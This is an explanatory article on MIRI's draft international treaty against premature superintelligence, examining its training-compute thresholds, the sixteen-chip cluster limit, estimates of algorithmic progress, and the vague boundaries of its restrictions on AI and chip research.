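# Restrictions on dangerous AI research in MIRI's draft treaty against premature superintelligence

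## The draft agreement and its limits on computing power

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains a draft treaty that would stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until people know how to build it safely. The treaty would do this mainly by capping the computing power used to train an AI and monitoring the specialised chips that supply that power. Aaron Scher, David Abecassis, Peter Barnett and Brian Abeyta, who wrote the paper, belong to the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. MIRI dates from 2000 and began with technical research on AI safety. According to its earlier report *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), it turned towards policy and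 public communication from mid-2023.

The authors want a halt because they think AI companies are on course to reach ASI before anyone solves alignment, the problem of giving an AI goals compatible with human survival. They emphasize that many experts estimate roughly a 10% chance that future AI causes human extinction, and argue that no other field would tolerate a risk that large. The halt could last decades, though people could keep using existing AI. The authors acknowledge several drawbacks, including lost benefits from more capable AI, the end of the American lead, costs to industry and financial markets, a risk that inspections leak secrets, and some new opportunities for authoritarian governments, though they think fewer than the present course creates.

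Article II of the draft defines ASI as any AI with enough superhuman ability to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. It defines ASI by what it could do because an inspector can't check whether an AI is "smarter than humans." Nobody could safely test for the ability to destroy humanity either, so the article presumes that anyone who develops AI beyond the draft's training limits without authorization is trying to build ASI. In practice, whether a developer is legally treated as trying to build ASI therefore depends mostly on these numerical limits.

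### The texts and the politics

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argued in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that ASI built with anything like current techniques would lead to human extinction. The book's website carries a predecessor to the draft agreement, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* (called the book's draft from here on). Its writers say they are neither policymakers nor well versed in international law, and they ask readers to treat the numbers as guesses.

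The November 2025 draft keeps those guesses unchanged, at least for training and for chips. The bigger change is that it gives control to the United States and China. The book's draft would create an International Superintelligence Agency under a council of fifteen states, the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected members, with most decisions made by majority vote. The November 2025 draft also requires written approval for a declared training run from inspectors of both countries who are present in the facility, whereas the book's draft lets the run go ahead if the agency doesn't respond within thirty days.

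MIRI announced the report on 18 November 2025. The four authors then presented a shorter version at the second conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. It appeared in the conference proceedings in July 2026, under the same title, as Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026). That version omits the appendices, including the treaty text, so readers who want the articles themselves need the November 2025 report. In May 2026 the institute published a plain-language digest of all fifteen articles, MIRI's *Summary*.

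Scher and colleagues state in their abstract that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist. In mid-2025, they judged that neither the American nor the Chinese government was worried enough about ASI to agree to a halt. MIRI replies that states often lack the will for a policy until it emerges suddenly, perhaps after a crisis or a near miss. It outlines a staged route to an agreement, in which secure channels between American and Chinese officials come early, well before any limit on training.

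In September 2026, Trump and Xi agreed on a channel of roughly this kind, as CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Their positions looked further apart when they met in Shenzhen in November, as reported in Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). A day after the meeting, Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" for AI, according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), though China's short record of the talks adds little detail. This is more contact than MIRI could point to in 2025, but it is still far from a cap on training.

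### Training, inference and FLOP

Modern AI systems are neural networks whose behaviour depends on billions or trillions of adjustable numbers called parameters, or weights. Training is the computation that sets those numbers. It usually begins with pre-training, in which the developer fits the parameters to very large datasets so that the model learns general patterns. Post-training then shapes the model further, for instance by fine-tuning it on chosen examples or by reinforcement learning, which rewards good results.

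In the draft, "training run" covers any computation that optimizes an AI's parameters. The draft also counts any further training of a model that existed before the agreement took effect as "post-training", even if engineers would call it something else.

Inference means running a finished model, for example to answer a user's question, without changing its parameters. The draft does not cap the computation used for inference, so people can keep using existing AI services. Scher and colleagues chose this approach partly because inspectors can tell much more easily whether somebody is creating a new AI than whether an existing one is doing something dangerous. They also judged, as of August 2025, that existing models did not obviously seem capable enough for their inference to speed up the creation of ASI by much. They concede that once a model can cause catastrophe simply by running, or can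 automate much of AI research, governments would have to control inference as well, by more invasive means.

Leaving inference out creates a second difficulty. Developers can get better answers from the same model by using more computation each time they run it, and *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* warns that rapid growth in this practice could undermine rules based on training thresholds.

The draft measures training by the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP), or steps of arithmetic, that it uses. Chip speed is measured in FLOP per second, and the draft's reference chip is the NVIDIA H100, a data-centre chip that performs 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers (FP16). Many developers now train with less precise 8-bit numbers (FP8), which the H100 processes about twice as fast. The draft counts either the raw number of operations or the FP16 equivalent, whichever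 is higher, so that no one can lower the count by changing format.

### The thresholds and the sixteen-chip line

Three limits apply to training, and a fourth applies to hardware. The last column of the table shows how long 16 H100s would take to reach each training limit.

| Limit | Amount | Effect | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitored Threshold | 10²² FLOP | Larger runs need approval and monitoring | 7.3 days |
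| Strict Post-training Threshold | 10²³ FLOP | Bans larger post-training runs, including on older models | about 73 days |
| Strict Threshold | 10²⁴ FLOP | Bans larger training runs | 2 years |

Sixteen H100s is also the fourth limit. Anyone with a cluster above 16 H100-equivalents would have to keep it in a declared facility, open to inspection, and each government would have 120 days to find and register such clusters in its territory. Chips count as one cluster if they sit in the same place, if links faster than 25 gigabits per second join them, or if they work together over a network. Three standard eight-chip servers in one building are already too many. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, which MIRI compares to the cluster of a well-funded university lab, so few private owners would come near the line by accident. (The figure is twice what the book itself names as clearly safe.)

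The times in the table show how the two kinds of limit work together. Scher and colleagues assume FP8 arithmetic and 50% utilization, meaning that the chips run at half their theoretical speed, and call these settings realistic but optimistic. Each chip then performs about 990 trillion operations per second, and sixteen perform 1.6 × 10¹⁶. At that speed, 10²² operations take about 630,000 seconds, or 7.3 days, and 10²⁴ take a hundred times as long. A hobbyist or a small lab can therefore train modest models on unmonitored hardware, but anyone trying to cross the prohibited line on the largest unmonitored cluster would have to run it for two years.

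A cluster small enough to be legal could exceed the post-training limit, which caps modifications to older models, in about ten weeks. This figure is calculated from the times the authors give for the other two limits. The older models are the strong ones. Between 50 and 100 models had passed 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, and developers have publicly released the weights of many of them. The authors accept that no government can stop people from using those models, but they hope to prevent large modifications. Small clusters are fast enough to make such modifications, so preventing them depends on the ban and on somebody noticing violations.

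The Strict Threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP is low by industry standards. A training run of that size costs around a million dollars, according to MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about four times as much computation for its R1 model, and roughly 30 models had passed 10²⁵ FLOP by 2025, beginning with OpenAI's GPT-4. MIRI deliberately set the threshold below the existing frontier because it did not expect the agreement to start for a year or two. By then, algorithmic progress (better methods and data, which give the same capability for less computation) would allow a run of 10²⁴ FLOP to produce a more capable model. MIRI cites the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 as a precedent for setting a limit below existing levels, since its signatories had to scrap dozens of warships to comply.

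Nobody knows whether 10²⁴ is low enough. MIRI calls the number a gamble that no one could train an ASI with that much computation and the methods available before the agreement. MIRI does not treat the exact value as settled, and the draft lets the agreement's governing bodies change it.

### Why regulate computation at all

Scher and colleagues would rather limit what an AI can do than the computation used to train it. But no one can reliably predict a new model's abilities before training, and a developer can test a dangerous model only after it exists. Scaling laws are formulas that relate the computation used in pre-training to a model's error on held-out data. They hold only while methods and data quality stay fixed, and a lower error does not translate into any particular ability. The draft limits computation instead because a developer can estimate it before training begins and an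 outsider can check it.

FLOP count is a rough proxy for a model's capability. MIRI acknowledges that a model with better data and algorithms can outperform one that used more FLOP, that the effect of extra computation in post-training and inference is uncertain, and that engineers still disagree about how to count FLOP.

The other half of the reason is that frontier training takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips, and very few companies can supply them. NVIDIA designs the vast majority of these chips. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC fabricates around 90% of the most advanced processors that go into them, most on a type of production line that probably exists in only two or three plants. A single Dutch company, ASML, makes the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits, and two or three firms dominate the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. China's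 emerging domestic supply chain is an exception, as the authors acknowledge, but a government can still track AI chips from the factory far more easily than it can track software.

Finding chips that already exist is harder, and this is where the sixteen-chip limit looks weakest. Scher and colleagues think that data centres with 100,000 chips are easy to find and that those with 10,000 probably are too. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect serious difficulty below 100. MIRI says that a cluster of 16 H100s probably can't be monitored reliably. The two-year figure therefore applies only to people who respect the chip limit and break only the training limit. At the same efficiency, somebody who hid 100 H100s could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about four months, and somebody who hid 1,000 could do it in under two weeks. The draft therefore backs the caps with sales records, intelligence gathering, short-notice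 inspections and protection for whistleblowers.

### The governing bodies

Two bodies would run the agreement. The Executive Council sets policy and the budget. Its only members at first are the United States and China, each with a veto, and it acts only when its members agree. The Coalition Technical Body (CTB) does the daily work under a Director-General whom the Council appoints for four years. In an emergency, the Director-General can immediately change the FLOP thresholds, the cluster limit or the boundaries of restricted research, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it.

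For a training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the developer's government would have to give the CTB the training code, supervised access to the data and an estimate of the total computation. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve the run on site, after checking that the code uses only methods on the AI Technique Whitelist, the CTB's list of approved techniques. Either side can refuse, which gives each country assurance about the other but also lets it stall the other's legitimate projects. The CTB can exempt work it considers safe, such as medical technology or self-driving vehicles, and may let such projects exceed the Strict Threshold, unless a Council member vetoes the exemption.

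A cap on computation alone does not stop models from becoming more capable, because a developer with a better method can get a more capable model from the same number of operations. The draft therefore also limits research in Article VIII and provides for verifying compliance in Article IX.

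## Why limits on computing power weaken if research continues

Scher and colleagues want to restrict research because better methods would otherwise undo the caps on computation. They concede that restricting research is "normally a bad idea" and say the prospect doesn't excite them, but they think a long halt can't work without it.

Scher and colleagues describe three dangers. The first is steady progress. They cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. The second is a sudden jump, such as the transformer, the network design that Google researchers introduced in 2017 and that language models still use. It alone cut the computation needed by an estimated factor of 7.2, equal to almost two years of ordinary progress. Steady progress would give governments plenty of warning that the treaty was weakening, but a jump might give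 them very little. The third is a successful approach to AI outside deep learning (the training of large neural networks). They expect such an approach to need far fewer chips, and they accept that their agreement would not work against it. They argue that large reductions in computation must still be possible because people learn from much less data than today's AI does.

### What a threefold saving does to the caps

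Suppose the threefold yearly saving continues after the treaty takes effect and applies equally to small and large training runs. A model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today would take 10²² after about 4.2 years, since 3 to the power 4.2 is roughly 100. Anyone could then train it below the Monitored Threshold, without an inspector's approval.

Continued research also shortens the time small clusters need to train a capable model. Sixteen H100s, the most that anyone may keep unmonitored, need two years to train a model with 10²⁴ operations. After one year of progress they could train an equally capable model in about 244 days, after two years in 81 days and after three in 27. To keep the training time at two years, governments would have to cut the unmonitored limit to a third every year, which would take it from 16 H100s to one in about 2.5 years. MIRI already doubts that inspectors can reliably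 find clusters of 16. Scher and colleagues expect that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, and they consider monitoring those morally undesirable even if it were possible.

A jump would do the same damage at once. Another invention worth 7.2 times would cut the two years to about 100 days.

Peter Barnett, who co-wrote the draft with three others, has since restated the argument in *The Closing Window* (Barnett 2026). He concludes that governments would probably need some limits on research to restrain AI for more than a few months. His table rates continued algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse, but hardware that has spread too widely to track as only difficult.

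### The separate case against better chips

The draft also restricts chip research, for a different reason. A faster chip doesn't loosen a cap on operations, because 10²⁴ operations is the same amount of computation on any hardware. It doesn't loosen the sixteen-chip limit either, because that limit is based on speed, so a chip twice as fast as an H100 counts as two.

Inspectors can detect large data centres partly by the electricity they draw. A more efficient chip does the same work with less power, so Scher and colleagues expect a cluster of such chips to be easier to hide. They also want to stop research into new ways of making chips, because tracking chips depends on production staying complicated and concentrated in a few factories. Barnett calls the idea of a new manufacturing method that needs no giant factory speculative, and notes that new semiconductor processes have historically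 taken decades to mature.

Cheaper computation seems to weaken the limits more slowly than better algorithms do. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the improvement in computation per dollar at about 1.3 times a year, compared with 3 times for algorithms.

### How fast algorithms improve

The threefold figure comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). The paper used more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023 to fit a statistical model in which efficiency grows exponentially with time. It found that the computation needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. That is an efficiency gain of 2.8 times a year, or some 22,000 times over the whole period. The data stop in 2023 and cover only pre-training.

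Anson Ho, who led that study, has become less sure of it. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), he gives a wider interval of 1.5 to 64 times a year, recalculated with newer data. He also accepts the researcher Parker Whitfill's criticism that the statistical model falsely assumed all developers have equally good software at any one time. Correcting for this might make the estimated growth rate as much as nine times slower. Ho's best guess, which he treats as rough, still went up to about 10 times a year when post-training is included, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50.

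Other recent estimates are also above three. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates about 6 times a year with its main method, which places models from different years on a single scale of capability. Aaron Scher, the draft's first author, got a much higher number in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). He tracked how the least computation used to reach each level of a ten-benchmark index changed from 2023 to 2025. The requirement fell 16-fold a year at the median level and nearly 60-fold in a weighted average. He expected a 20-fold fall the following year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

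The results for single levels ranged from 2 times a year to about 30,000 times. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah took this spread as a sign that the method was unreliable. He also objected that developers may tune later models to the benchmarks, and that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, shift some of the computation from training to inference. But he agreed that 3 times a year was too low for what Scher was measuring.

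Scher measured how quickly followers catch up with a capability that someone else has already reached. Followers can take a shortcut called distillation, which means training a small model on the output of a larger one. This helps the small model match the larger one, but as Ho points out in Epoch AI's review, it doesn't give access to capabilities beyond those of the larger model. Scher's rates are therefore some evidence of how soon small clusters could match the best pre-treaty models under a halt. They probably overstate how soon anyone could surpass those models, which is what the treaty exists to prevent.

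### Whether the gains appear at small scale

The calculation above assumed that small runs benefit as much as large ones. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this by training small models and removing one modern improvement at a time. The improvements they tested, together with other studies' estimates for those they couldn't test, came to less than a 100-fold gain at small scale, far below 22,000-fold.

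Gundlach and colleagues argue that most of the gap comes from two changes that help more as developers use more computing power. One is the move to transformers from an older design, the LSTM. In their experiments, the transformer's advantage rose from 7.9 times at an easy target to 29 times at a harder one, and they extrapolate that it reaches 352 times at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a typical amount of computation for training a notable model in 2023. The other is a correction, published in 2022, to how developers divide computing power between a bigger model and more data. Together the two changes account for 88% of the progress they could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale.

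The risks the draft addresses all arise at what this literature calls large scale, so the experiments' small-scale results don't show that small clusters are harmless. The largest experiment used about 10¹⁸ FLOP, which sixteen H100s can perform in roughly a minute. The same cluster can reach 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, where the extrapolated gains are large, in under ten days.

The finding also weakens the case for the threefold figure. If developers switched to transformers once and then only built bigger ones, with no new ideas, their algorithms would still seem to improve every year when measured against LSTMs, because the transformer's advantage over LSTMs grows with the computing budget. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that one such series of models would improve by 63% a year against LSTMs and not at all against ordinary transformers. A treaty that freezes computing budgets would end this kind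 of progress without any ban on research, and Gundlach and colleagues say that regulatory limits on computing might slow algorithmic progress substantially.

The result's reliability is uncertain. Ho and colleagues had looked for such an effect in their own data and found it negligible. In a later review, Ho takes the result seriously but notes that it rests on extrapolating across five orders of magnitude. He also observes that models kept improving in the previous year without much growth in training computation, and he thinks better data explains this more easily.

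Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, measured the gains directly. They combined published model recipes and public datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025, and trained each combination from scratch using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. Better data had cut the compute needed by a factor of 12 and better model design by a factor of 3.7. Together, they cut it by a factor of 1.57 a year. Patel and Han warn that their runs were too small to show some gains, and they left out synthetic data and post-training. If they are right about data, a ban that covered only new algorithms would miss most of the progress.

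Steven Byrnes is even more sceptical. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), he estimates that, apart from the transformer and the 2022 correction, core learning algorithms have improved less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30% a year. He stresses that he is not an expert on training language models. The next table applies several of these rates to the draft's limits, assuming each rate stays constant.

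| Yearly saving | Source and what it covers | Years until 10²² FLOP does the work of 10²⁴ | Years until one H100 does the work of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3× | Byrnes, core learning algorithms only | 17.6 | 10.6 |
| 1.57× | Patel and Han, pre-training at very small scale | 10.2 | 6.1 |
| 2.1× | Gundlach and colleagues, with growing budgets | 6.2 | 3.7 |
| 3× | Ho and colleagues, pre-training to 2023 | 4.2 | 2.5 |
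| 10× | Epoch AI, including post-training | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| 20× | Scher, catching up with existing models | 1.5 | 0.9 |

MIRI wants a halt that could last decades, and the caps would not stay effective that long at any of these rates. For a shorter pause, the choice of estimate matters a great deal. Over five years, the computation needed falls about tenfold at Patel and Han's rate, but 243-fold if it falls threefold each year. Even after a tenfold fall, governments would have to lower the limit on unmonitored clusters to below two H100s to keep the two-year barrier.

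The sceptical evidence also makes the other two dangers look worse. If a couple of inventions produced most of the historical gain, then progress comes in jumps, and the transformer's gain is far more than 7.2-fold at today's scale of training. Reasoning models may be a more recent example. One estimate in Epoch AI's review equates the early ones with a roughly tenfold reduction in training computation on some benchmarks. Even though Byrnes thinks the steady-progress figures are inflated, he expects a future kind of AI that would need very little computation to reach human-level generality. There is little direct evidence for that forecast.

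### Whether chip limits already slow research

Researchers test new methods by training models with them, so a shortage of chips should slow discovery as well. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI used 10% of its research computing in 2024 for final training runs and the rest for experiments and other training that never reached a public product. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) treats experimental computing as the only input to algorithmic progress, partly because that makes the model simpler. If this were true, limits on chips would achieve much of what a research ban would.

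Gundlach and colleagues give another reason to think that a shortage of computing power would hinder research. A method that helps only at large scale can look unremarkable in a small test, so researchers without big clusters may never notice its value. Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has described the opposite problem, in which many ideas look good in small tests and then disappoint in large ones.

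MIRI cites an earlier empirical study, *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025), which catalogued 36 innovations used in two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated the computation behind each original paper. Researchers could have developed about half of the innovations with only eight H100s, and about half with no more total computation than OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019. A quarter needed hardware for testing but almost no training. The experiments in the original transformer paper took around 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which sixteen H100s could now repeat in about 42 minutes. Barnett concludes that caps on computation alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

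His numbers cover only the experiments that researchers published, not the failures before them or the large-scale tests that often came after. He also had no access to the internal work of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and he excluded post-training. Among innovations that need real training, the computation used has also grown about 2.5 times a year, and on that trend the median one would take 10²⁴ FLOP by 2028. Chip limits might then slow research. But researchers who are short of chips would waste less, and might look for methods that suit small clusters, which are the methods that most threaten the treaty.

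The draft leaves plenty of room for experiments because it caps the size of a training run but not the number of runs below 10²² FLOP, which need no approval. Chip limits would probably still slow algorithm research, though nobody can yet say by how much. Cunningham and colleagues report an inconclusive attempt to measure how far extra researchers can make up for a shortage of chips for experiments.

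### What 10²⁴ FLOP buys

The most direct test would compare models from different years that were trained with the same amount of computation. Epoch AI's review includes one such pair. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025, used about as much training computation as GPT-3 did in 2020 and scores far higher on a broad test of knowledge. From this comparison, Ho estimates that the training computation needed for a given level of performance fell by a factor of 2 to 5 each year. Both models are below the Strict Threshold.

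DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a Chinese model nearer to the threshold, took an estimated 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and scored 65.9 on Scher's index when it came out in September 2025. In his exchange with Scher, Shah forecast that a year later somebody would reach 65 with about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, with an 80% interval from 6 × 10²² to 10²⁴. Scher thought this quite likely. If the forecast was right, a treaty signed today would allow developers, subject to approval, to train a new model as good as a 2025 model that used nearly four times the treaty's limit.

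That date has passed, but the evidence for checking the forecast is poor. Cunningham and colleagues wrote in the same month that compute estimates for models released since 2024 are uncertain, and that they want companies to publish better figures.

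## Which research the draft restricts, and where the boundary is unclear

Article VIII of the November 2025 draft aims to keep better methods from eroding the caps. It restricts research that would "materially advance toward ASI" or undermine verification, whether the research belongs to machine learning or to some other approach to AI. Scher and colleagues list four categories:

- improvements in training general-purpose AI that would "significantly" raise its capabilities toward superintelligence, or "dramatically" cut the computation needed to develop it
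- decentralized training methods that would let someone develop ASI outside monitored facilities, and training methods designed specifically to evade the FLOP limits
- advances in manufacturing AI-relevant chips or their components
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

The draft specifies the number format in its definition of FLOP, but it does not define "materially", "significantly", "dramatically" or "general-purpose". It is also unclear whether the list of restricted research is complete, since the article introduces it with "includes".

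The draft allows and encourages application-specific research, as long as it doesn't advance general cognitive abilities. Its examples include medical diagnosis, drug discovery, climate modelling and robots for particular tasks. They also include "scientific discovery", which is odd, because an AI that could make discoveries across the sciences would need very general abilities.

The CTB's Research Controls division would sort all Restricted Research into two classes, Controlled and Banned. Governments would have to monitor Controlled Research and let the division review it, and they would have to prevent Banned Research. The draft gives no criteria for choosing between the classes, so nobody could tell from Article VIII alone whether a particular project would be banned or only monitored.

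Governments also promise not to help with Banned Research anywhere, which rules out funding, hosting, publishing or teaching it, and supplying controlled tools or chips for it. The list is long because people could split a project across borders. In the paper's example, a company in one country hires someone in a second country to remotely operate chips in a third, and each government remains responsible for its own part. Universities would probably worry most about the ban on teaching. A course on methods that everyone knew before the treaty is presumably still legal, but the article has no clause exempting it.

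### How the boundary moves

Because the wording is so loose, the Research Controls division holds much of the power. Each country in the agreement sends it a representative. The division answers questions about what Article VIII covers, and it can change both the definition of Restricted Research and the line between Controlled and Banned. Scher and colleagues compare it to the National Nuclear Security Administration, which makes everyday decisions about what counts as a nuclear secret in the United States. Researchers, organizations and governments can ask the division for a ruling or a change. Asking before starting a project would help a good deal with the vagueness, but the article sets no deadline for an answer and does not specify whether work may go ahead in the meantime.

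Article VIII refers to Article III for the procedure, but Article III omits Article VIII from the list of articles for which the Director-General can propose needed changes. This appears to be a mistake, and the corresponding list on the If Anyone Builds It website includes Article VIII. The emergency power does cover restricted research, so read literally, the draft would let the Director-General move the boundary for thirty days but provide no ordinary procedure for moving it permanently.

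The veto is a more serious problem. Under the book's draft, a majority could settle a disputed change after 24 hours, but now either the United States or China can block it. If an American company found a method that cut training computation tenfold, the Director-General could restrict further work on it the same day, but the restriction would lapse after thirty days if either government withheld its approval. A government whose companies led in the method would have a motive to withhold it. The veto can also favour caution, since neither country could loosen the rules alone. But it makes the boundary hard to move in either direction, which is awkward when the methods keep changing.

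### From the book's draft to the November 2025 draft

The book's draft has no general test. Research falls under it by meeting any one of five conditions, most of them broad.

| Subject | Book's draft | November 2025 draft |
|---|---|---|
| General test | None beyond the listed conditions | Research must materially advance toward ASI or undermine verification |
| Training methods | Any improvement in frontier methods that makes models more capable, or makes AI more efficient to develop, deploy or use | Only "significant" gains in capability or "dramatic" savings, for general-purpose AI |
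| Decentralized training | All such methods, plus any optimized for consumer hardware | Methods that would enable ASI outside monitored facilities, or that target the FLOP limits |
| AI outside machine learning | All research | The same test as for machine learning |
| Chip manufacturing and design | All advances relevant to AI | The same categories, under the general test |
| Application-specific work | No exemption in the article | Legal and encouraged |

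Read literally, the book's draft would cover a training method that only made the finished chatbot slightly cheaper to run. It would also cover all AI research outside machine learning, including old and mostly harmless subjects such as automated planning. Both drafts use the same definition of AI. Scher and colleagues admit that this definition may be too broad, and they would like to refine it so that it clearly excludes obviously safe systems such as spellcheckers.

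The newer draft drops the blanket restriction on other approaches. Its notes name a few that governments might restrict later if they seemed likely to lead to ASI, such as connectomics (mapping the wiring of brains), fast genetic algorithms, and older AI methods based on hand-written rules. This narrower restriction is much easier to defend to computer scientists, but it requires someone to recognize a promising new approach before it succeeds.

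### Whether the narrower wording still works

Most progress in training methods could come from gains too small to call dramatic. Suppose researchers find ten independent improvements in a year that each cut the computation needed by 10%. If the savings multiply, a developer then needs 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, of the original computation. That is close to the threefold yearly saving that the authors cite as a reason for restricting research. After 44 such improvements, a model that once took 10²⁴ FLOP would take less than 10²², and its developer would no longer need approval.

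In the notes to Article VIII, Scher and colleagues write that the ban would need to cover all research that might make AI more capable or more efficient to train, including advances in inference. That fits the book's draft quite well but is much wider than the rule in the November 2025 text. The notes may be left over from the earlier draft. If so, Scher and colleagues narrowed the rule without answering their own argument for a broad one.

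In the new wording, "materially" might reasonably be read to let the division add small gains together and restrict a whole line of work, but a researcher could fairly object that one paper with a 2% saving did nothing dramatic. The AI Technique Whitelist partly closes this gap, because developers could not use an unlisted method in a run above 10²² FLOP. It doesn't cover smaller runs, and it wouldn't stop people who are already breaking the rules from using methods they find in published papers.

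The restriction on decentralized training has the same weakness. Researchers might develop a method for training across scattered chips with slow connections purely to save money, rather than to evade the limits. The method might also be several steps short of enabling ASI, and each step could be legal on its own.

Even large gains are hard to identify in time, because the article restricts research based on what it would do, and small tests may not show that. Biologists had an easier task at the 1975 Asilomar conference, which the paper cites as a precedent for voluntary limits on research. The guidelines that followed could name particular forbidden experiments, such as cloning DNA from highly pathogenic organisms. AI researchers have no comparable list of experiments that would lead to the next advance like the transformer.

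Under the present text, a small improvement in training is neither Controlled nor Banned, and the CTB would learn about it mainly by inspecting medium-sized training runs after somebody had put it to use. One possible fix is to count every improvement in training as Restricted Research and use "dramatically" to separate Controlled from Banned research. Small improvements would then stay legal, but governments would have to monitor them.

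The newer draft is also unclear about whether it restricts research on training data. The book's draft relies on a defined term, "methods used to create frontier models", which covers data curation and data generation as well as architectures and optimizers. Article II of the newer draft keeps the definition, but Article VIII no longer uses the term, so lawyers could argue about whether a better dataset is an improvement to a training method. Patel and Han's results suggest that the answer matters a great deal.

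### The chip categories

The two hardware categories have the opposite problem because they lack a qualifier like "significantly". Only the general test keeps them from covering every improvement in AI chips, however small. Scher and colleagues want to restrict efficient chips because they are easier to hide, so a regulator could argue that even modest gains in efficiency undermine verification.

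It is also unclear which chips count. Article II defines AI chips as circuits designed primarily for AI computation and leaves the details to an unwritten annex. The definition includes GPUs, which also draw the graphics in video games, and NPUs, which are in many recent phones and laptops. It may also include chips designed for something else, if people can effectively repurpose them. MIRI acknowledges that no clear line separates AI chips from other advanced chips. The sixteen-chip limit avoids this problem because it is measured in computing speed, whatever the chip is for. Article VIII has no such measure, so somebody would have to decide whether a new phone processor, for example, is an AI chip.

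Manufacturing research is even harder to divide into restricted and permitted work. Scher and colleagues note that some production processes make both AI chips and smartphone chips. Inspectors can easily tell the finished chips apart, for example by the large high-bandwidth memory on an AI chip, but an improvement to a shared process has no feature that identifies it as AI research. Restricting it would also hold back phones and ordinary computers.

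The draft restricts any advance in the fabrication of AI-relevant chips, but the stated reason is only to stop new ways of making chips that nobody could track. A rule limited to methods that don't need a large, conspicuous factory would fit that reason better and do much less damage.

### Five cases near the boundary

Scher and colleagues do not rule on cases like the ones below. The answers are inferences from the draft's wording, and the Research Controls division could decide any of them differently.

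An optimizer is the procedure that adjusts a model's parameters during training. Suppose a graduate student invents one that saves 5% of the computation. The book's draft would restrict this work because it lists optimizers and covers any gain in efficiency. Under the November 2025 draft, the student could almost certainly develop and publish the optimizer, but developers would need the CTB's approval before using it in a monitored run.

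A new prompting method changes only the instructions to a finished model. The book's draft explicitly excludes prompting, but in a definition that Article VIII no longer uses. The newer text seems to reach the same result, because its first category covers only training. But the general test is wider than the categories, and a prompting method that let existing models do far more might well count as advancing toward ASI. None of the FLOP limits would apply, since prompting involves no training. The authors' notes on inference suggest that they would want to restrict such a method, but a researcher who read only the treaty could reasonably think it legal.

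A medical model would often be an easy case. A network that learns to find tumours in X-rays, for example, has almost no general abilities. The case is harder if medical researchers, who often have few examples to learn from, invent a way to train on much less data, because that method could work just as well for a general-purpose model. The exemption applies only if the research does not advance general cognitive abilities, so a medical purpose is not enough. Research on a narrow task can easily advance general abilities, as happened with the transformer, which its inventors presented in a paper about machine translation.

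Article VIII does not exempt alignment research, although the halt is meant to give that research time. Some alignment research also makes AI more capable. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, grew partly out of alignment research and became a standard way to make chatbots useful. Under the general test, a method like that could be illegal whatever its inventors intended. The Controlled class would suit such work, but the article has no instruction to put it there. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting the halt only once alignment researchers have a years-long record of solving their problems. If the division banned too much of their work, the treaty could prevent that condition from being met.

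The last case concerns mathematicians with no interest in AI. Training a neural network consists mostly of multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers, so a faster way to multiply them could reduce the computation needed for nearly all training. In 1969, Volker Strassen found that seven multiplications of smaller blocks could replace the usual eight. Many later methods help only with matrices far larger than those in AI, so Article VIII should not restrict them. But if a new method halved the operations needed in practice, a developer could do twice as much training within the same limit, because the draft counts the operations a computer actually performs.

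A tenfold saving would surely be "dramatic", but it is unclear whether a twofold one would be. It is also unclear whether a general result about matrices counts as a method for training AI, though it could still meet the general test. The mathematicians would have no particular reason to ask the division for a ruling, and nobody could take the result back once they had posted it. Article IX provides for reporting and containing accidental discoveries, but this helps only if the discoverers realize they have made one.

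### Defining the danger by what a system can do

Scher and colleagues anticipate the complaint that the restriction is too broad. They hope it can be relatively narrow, with negligible damage outside AI, but accept that it may have to be "somewhat broad within AI." This is a fair reply for software but much less convincing for chip manufacturing. It also doesn't address vagueness, since AI researchers would still need to know which projects are illegal.

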